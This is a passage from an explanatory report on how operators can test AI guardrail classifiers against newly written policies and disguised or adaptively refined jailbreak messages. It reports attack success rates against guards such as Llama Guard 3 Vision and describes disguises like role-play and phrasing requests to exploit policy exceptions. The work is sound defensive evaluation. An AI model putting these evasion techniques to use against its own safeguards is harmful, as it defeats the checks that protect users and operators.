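A joint test has to cover both known and new policies, each with plain and disguised messages. Developers often don't publish their training data, so the safest way for testers to get new policies is to write them after the guard's release. Testers can't assume that a guard adapts well to custom policies just because it accepts them. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* points out that the developers of LlavaGuard, an image guard advertised as configurable, trained and tested it under a single taxonomy.

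The known policies need just as much care because they are the baseline. If they cover weapons while the new ones cover diagnoses and discounts, disguising the messages may well reduce detection more under the new policies because the violations are milder. In Kang and colleagues' test, attacks tended to make guards miss mild violations more easily than severe ones. Testers can reduce this problem by choosing known policies that also cover mild violations. They can also compare only messages that received similar scores before being disguised, for example between 0.8 and 0.95.

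Next, each new policy needs a counterpart that permits what it forbids, so that every message about the disputed subject becomes a flip pair. For the health service, the counterpart could again be the policy of the tool for doctors. The guard should also classify the disguised messages under both policies. If it flags a diagnosis request written as a scene from a play both times, it is probably reacting to the role-play or the medical vocabulary rather than to the rule.

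The testers then disguise the violating messages and check that each one still breaks the rule. Suppose a guard catches 84% of the disguised messages that still break the rule, but rewriting has removed the violation from one message in ten. If the guard correctly lets those messages through and the testers count them as misses, its measured recall drops to 76%. A language model that rewrites messages may remove the violation more often when the rule is unfamiliar, which would make new policies look easier to evade than they are.

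People can also disagree about disguised content. In *CourtGuard*'s attack test, human labellers agreed unanimously on 88% of replies on average, but on only 64% when the request was hidden in indirect clues. At least two people should therefore label each altered message, with the policy in front of them and without seeing the guard's verdict.

For agents, software can do part of this work. Shang and colleagues ran each proposed action in a resettable environment and discarded actions that failed or didn't match the request. A program then compared the remaining actions' details with the rule, for example the amount of a transfer with the limit. People also reviewed the test labels. Automating this check is much harder for a rule about diagnoses, because a program can't look up whether a sentence amounts to a diagnosis.

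The test also needs permitted messages in the same disguises. For example, the test could pair each diagnosis request hidden in a play with a scene in which a doctor gives general advice about sleep. Without these messages, a guard could score very well by flagging all role-play, as Sangfor's original guard nearly did.

### Fixing the threshold before the test

Guards can return scores, labels or levels, so testers have to decide in advance which outputs count as a flag. *SafePyramid* notes that guards differ in how they use a user's policy and in what they output. With CourtGuard, someone has to decide whether "borderline" replies reach the user. Results for the guard from *AgentPolicyForge* depend heavily on whether only the highest level blocks an action.

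For a guard that returns scores, testers can set the threshold using a separate set of permitted messages, for example at the value where the guard flags 1% of them under known policies. They should then keep that threshold for the new policies. Choosing the best threshold for each new rule after seeing the results requires labelled examples, which an operator doesn't have on the first day of a new rule.

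The same threshold may flag 1% of permitted messages under one policy and 5% under another, so the test should report the false-positive rate for each policy, separately for plain and disguised messages.

### Attacks with a stated budget

A fixed set of disguised messages isn't enough, so the test also needs adaptive attacks.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, show how much the choice of attack can matter. They tested six guards on simulated household robots with 300 dangerous and 300 safe instructions. The table shows how often attacks got past two of the guards when these checked only the text of the instruction, before the robot planned its actions:

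| Type of attack | Llama Guard 3 Vision | EMBGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting in harmless-sounding words | 67.2% | 35.5% |
| Automatic refinement over ten rounds | 14.8% | 64.7% |
| Average of all five attacks | 40.0% | 33.1% |

EMBGuard did better on average, but it let through more than four times as many automatically refined attacks as Llama Guard 3 Vision. An operator should therefore check the results for each type of attack. The refinement used feedback from the robot's planning model, so it wasn't an adaptive attack on either guard.

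The budget should state

- how many attempts the attacker has for each message
- whether the attacker sees the guard's score or only its verdict
- whether the attacker can read the policy
- how much time, computing power and expertise the attacker has.

Testers have to allow the same number of attempts for known and new policies. If they allow 20, they could report the share of violations that got through after 1, 5 and 20 attempts. A guard that usually blocks the first attempt but often fails by the twentieth might be acceptable for a service that suspends accounts after repeated violations.

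House rules are easier to test because testers can study disguised requests for discounts or diagnoses without writing anything dangerous or taking special security precautions when they hire people.

A message that gets past the guard doesn't always cause harm, because the main model may refuse it or fail to carry it out. Without a guard, the attacks on the robots caused harm in only 47.7% of episodes on average. With Llama Guard 3 Vision, 40.0% of attacks got past the guard, but only 20.1% ended in harm. Testers should therefore measure the guard alone and then the whole system. The first result is better for comparing guards, and the second is closer to what the operator's users will experience.

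### An example with numbers

Suppose the health service's testers have followed these steps and measured recall in all four cases at one threshold. These are their invented results:

| | Plain messages | Disguised messages | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known policies | 92% | 84% | 8 points |
| New policies | 88% | 62% | 26 points |

Disguising messages lowers the guard's catch rate by 26 points under new policies and 8 points under known ones, an excess loss of 18 points. As a share of the violations the guard would otherwise catch, the loss is about 30% under new policies and 9% under known ones. Separate tests for new policies and for attacks would both look good, because the guard does almost as well with new policies as with known ones on plain messages, and disguise has only a small effect under known policies.

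Whether these 18 points mean anything depends on the number of messages. If the four cases contain different messages and the results are independent, the margin of error for the excess loss is

margin = 1.96 × √(sum of r(1 − r) / n)

where r is the recall in a case, n is the number of violating messages in each case, and the sum runs over all four cases. The four values of r(1 − r) add up to about 0.55. With n = 400, the margin is about 7 points, so the true excess loss is probably between 11 and 25 points. With n = 50, the margin is about 20 points, and the results would fit an excess loss of almost 40 points as well as no excess loss at all.

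Testers can get a more precise estimate from the same number of messages by testing each one in both plain and disguised form and counting those the guard misses only in disguise. If every message missed in plain form is also missed in disguise, the margin of error falls to about 5 points with 400 messages and 14 points with 50. Fifty pairs could therefore show that the loss is larger for new policies, but could measure the difference only very roughly.

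The number of policies matters too. Messages under the same rule tend to succeed or fail together, because a guard that misunderstands the rule will get many of them wrong. A standard correction divides the sample size by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of messages per rule and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Suppose ρ is 0.1. Four hundred messages spread over 10 rules are then worth only about 80 independent ones, and the margin for four separate groups grows from 7 to about 16 points. Spread over 40 rules, the same number of messages is worth about 210, and the margin is about 10 points.

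A developer who wants to claim that a guard handles new policies in general should therefore test many rules with a few messages each. The health service only needs to know how the guard handles its own rule, so it can use all its test messages on that one. But its result will be weak evidence of how the guard will handle the next rule the service writes.

Few operators can collect and label 400 messages the day they write a rule, but a test with 50 can still reveal a serious failure. If the guard misses 30 of 50 disguised requests, its true recall is very unlikely to be above 55%, and the operator shouldn't rely on it. A good result is less informative, because a guard that catches all 50 could still miss up to about 6% of such requests.

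### What false alarms cost on real traffic

About half of the items in many guard tests are violations. Real traffic usually contains far fewer, and this changes the meaning of a flag. Suppose one request in 1,000 violates the policy, and a guard has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. Out of 100,000 requests:

| | Requests | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Violating | 100 | 90 |
| Permitted | 99,900 | 999 |
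| Total | 100,000 | 1,089 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flags, about 8%, are correct. In a test set with equal numbers of violating and permitted items, the same guard would have a precision of 99%. If the operator blocks every flagged request, it blocks 11 legitimate requests for each violation. If staff instead spend two minutes reviewing each flag, the work takes about 36 hours.

At the 95.7% recall and 10.9% false-positive rate that CourtGuard had on its attack suite, fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. The real figure might be better, because ordinary traffic is probably easier to classify than the replies in that suite. Even so, high recall is not enough if most flags are false alarms.

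The burden also depends on how often people break the rule. They may ask a health chatbot for a diagnosis far more often than for something dangerous. If one request in 100 violates the rule, the same guard produces 1,890 flags, of which 900, or about 48%, are correct. The operator should use a random sample of its own traffic to estimate how common violations are.

This limits how far an operator can make up for weak robustness by lowering the threshold. In the earlier example, recall on disguised messages was 62% under new policies. Suppose a lower threshold raises it to 75% but also raises the false-positive rate from 1% to 3%. If 100 of every 100,000 requests are disguised violations, the guard would catch 13 more of them but wrongly flag about 2,000 more permitted requests.

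### Repeating the test when the policy changes

The results apply to the policy that the testers used. An operator who edits the policy should run the test again and compare individual verdicts between the two runs.

Suppose the health service adds an exception that lets users ask whether a symptom is a known side effect of their medicine. The testers identify the messages that have become permitted. The guard's verdict should change on those and stay the same on all the others. The old and new versions of the policy give the testers a new set of flip pairs with little extra work.

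An exception also gives users a new way to disguise a violation. Someone who wants to know whether a rash is shingles could phrase the question as one about side effects. Testers therefore have to write new disguised messages that exploit the exception, since the old ones can't cover it.

Translating a policy counts as an edit too. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026) describes guard policies written for chatbots that advise refugees and asylum seekers. Guards often gave different scores when the same policy was written in Farsi instead of English. An operator that serves users in several languages should test each version of the policy, even if a translator has confirmed that the versions mean the same thing.

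Replacing the model behind a guard can also change the guard's behaviour. In a demonstration that Pakzad describes, guards could search the web to check factual claims. One model averaged about four tool calls per run, while another averaged about one every five runs. The demonstration had only 35 participants and didn't test attacks, but the difference is a good reason to repeat the pre-deployment test when a supplier updates the model, even if the policy hasn't changed.

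Most of the repeated work is automatic. A full test has 3,200 messages, with 400 violating and 400 permitted in each of the four cases. Shieldstral would need 3,200 short model runs, and CourtGuard about 16,000 runs. People only have to label new messages and those whose correct verdict may have changed. The adaptive attacks take more effort, so an operator might repeat them only for the rules that an edit affects.

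### What the EU code and developers' frameworks ask

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the European Union's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can also show compliance in other ways, and the European Commission's enforcement powers start on 2 August 2026.

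The code's safety chapter covers providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, not the AI systems that others build on those models. Providers that sign it recognise the importance of continuously assessing whether their safeguards work. For an editable guard, that should include retesting it after a policy change. OpenAI, for example, often adjusts its policies after a launch, so pre-launch test results may not apply to the guard running a month later.

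Developers of the strongest models describe their safeguards in documents often called safety frameworks. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, has published a template for such a framework that draws mainly on the EU code. In the template's section on the effectiveness of safeguards, a developer could report results for known and new policies, with the attack budget and the false-positive rates.

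However, a developer can't test a rule that an operator hasn't written yet. The developer's tests can show how well the guard usually handles new policies, but the health service would still have to test the guard on its own rule against diagnoses. The code's safety chapter doesn't cover the health service as an operator, so the service would run that test only on its own initiative or because other rules or contracts require it.
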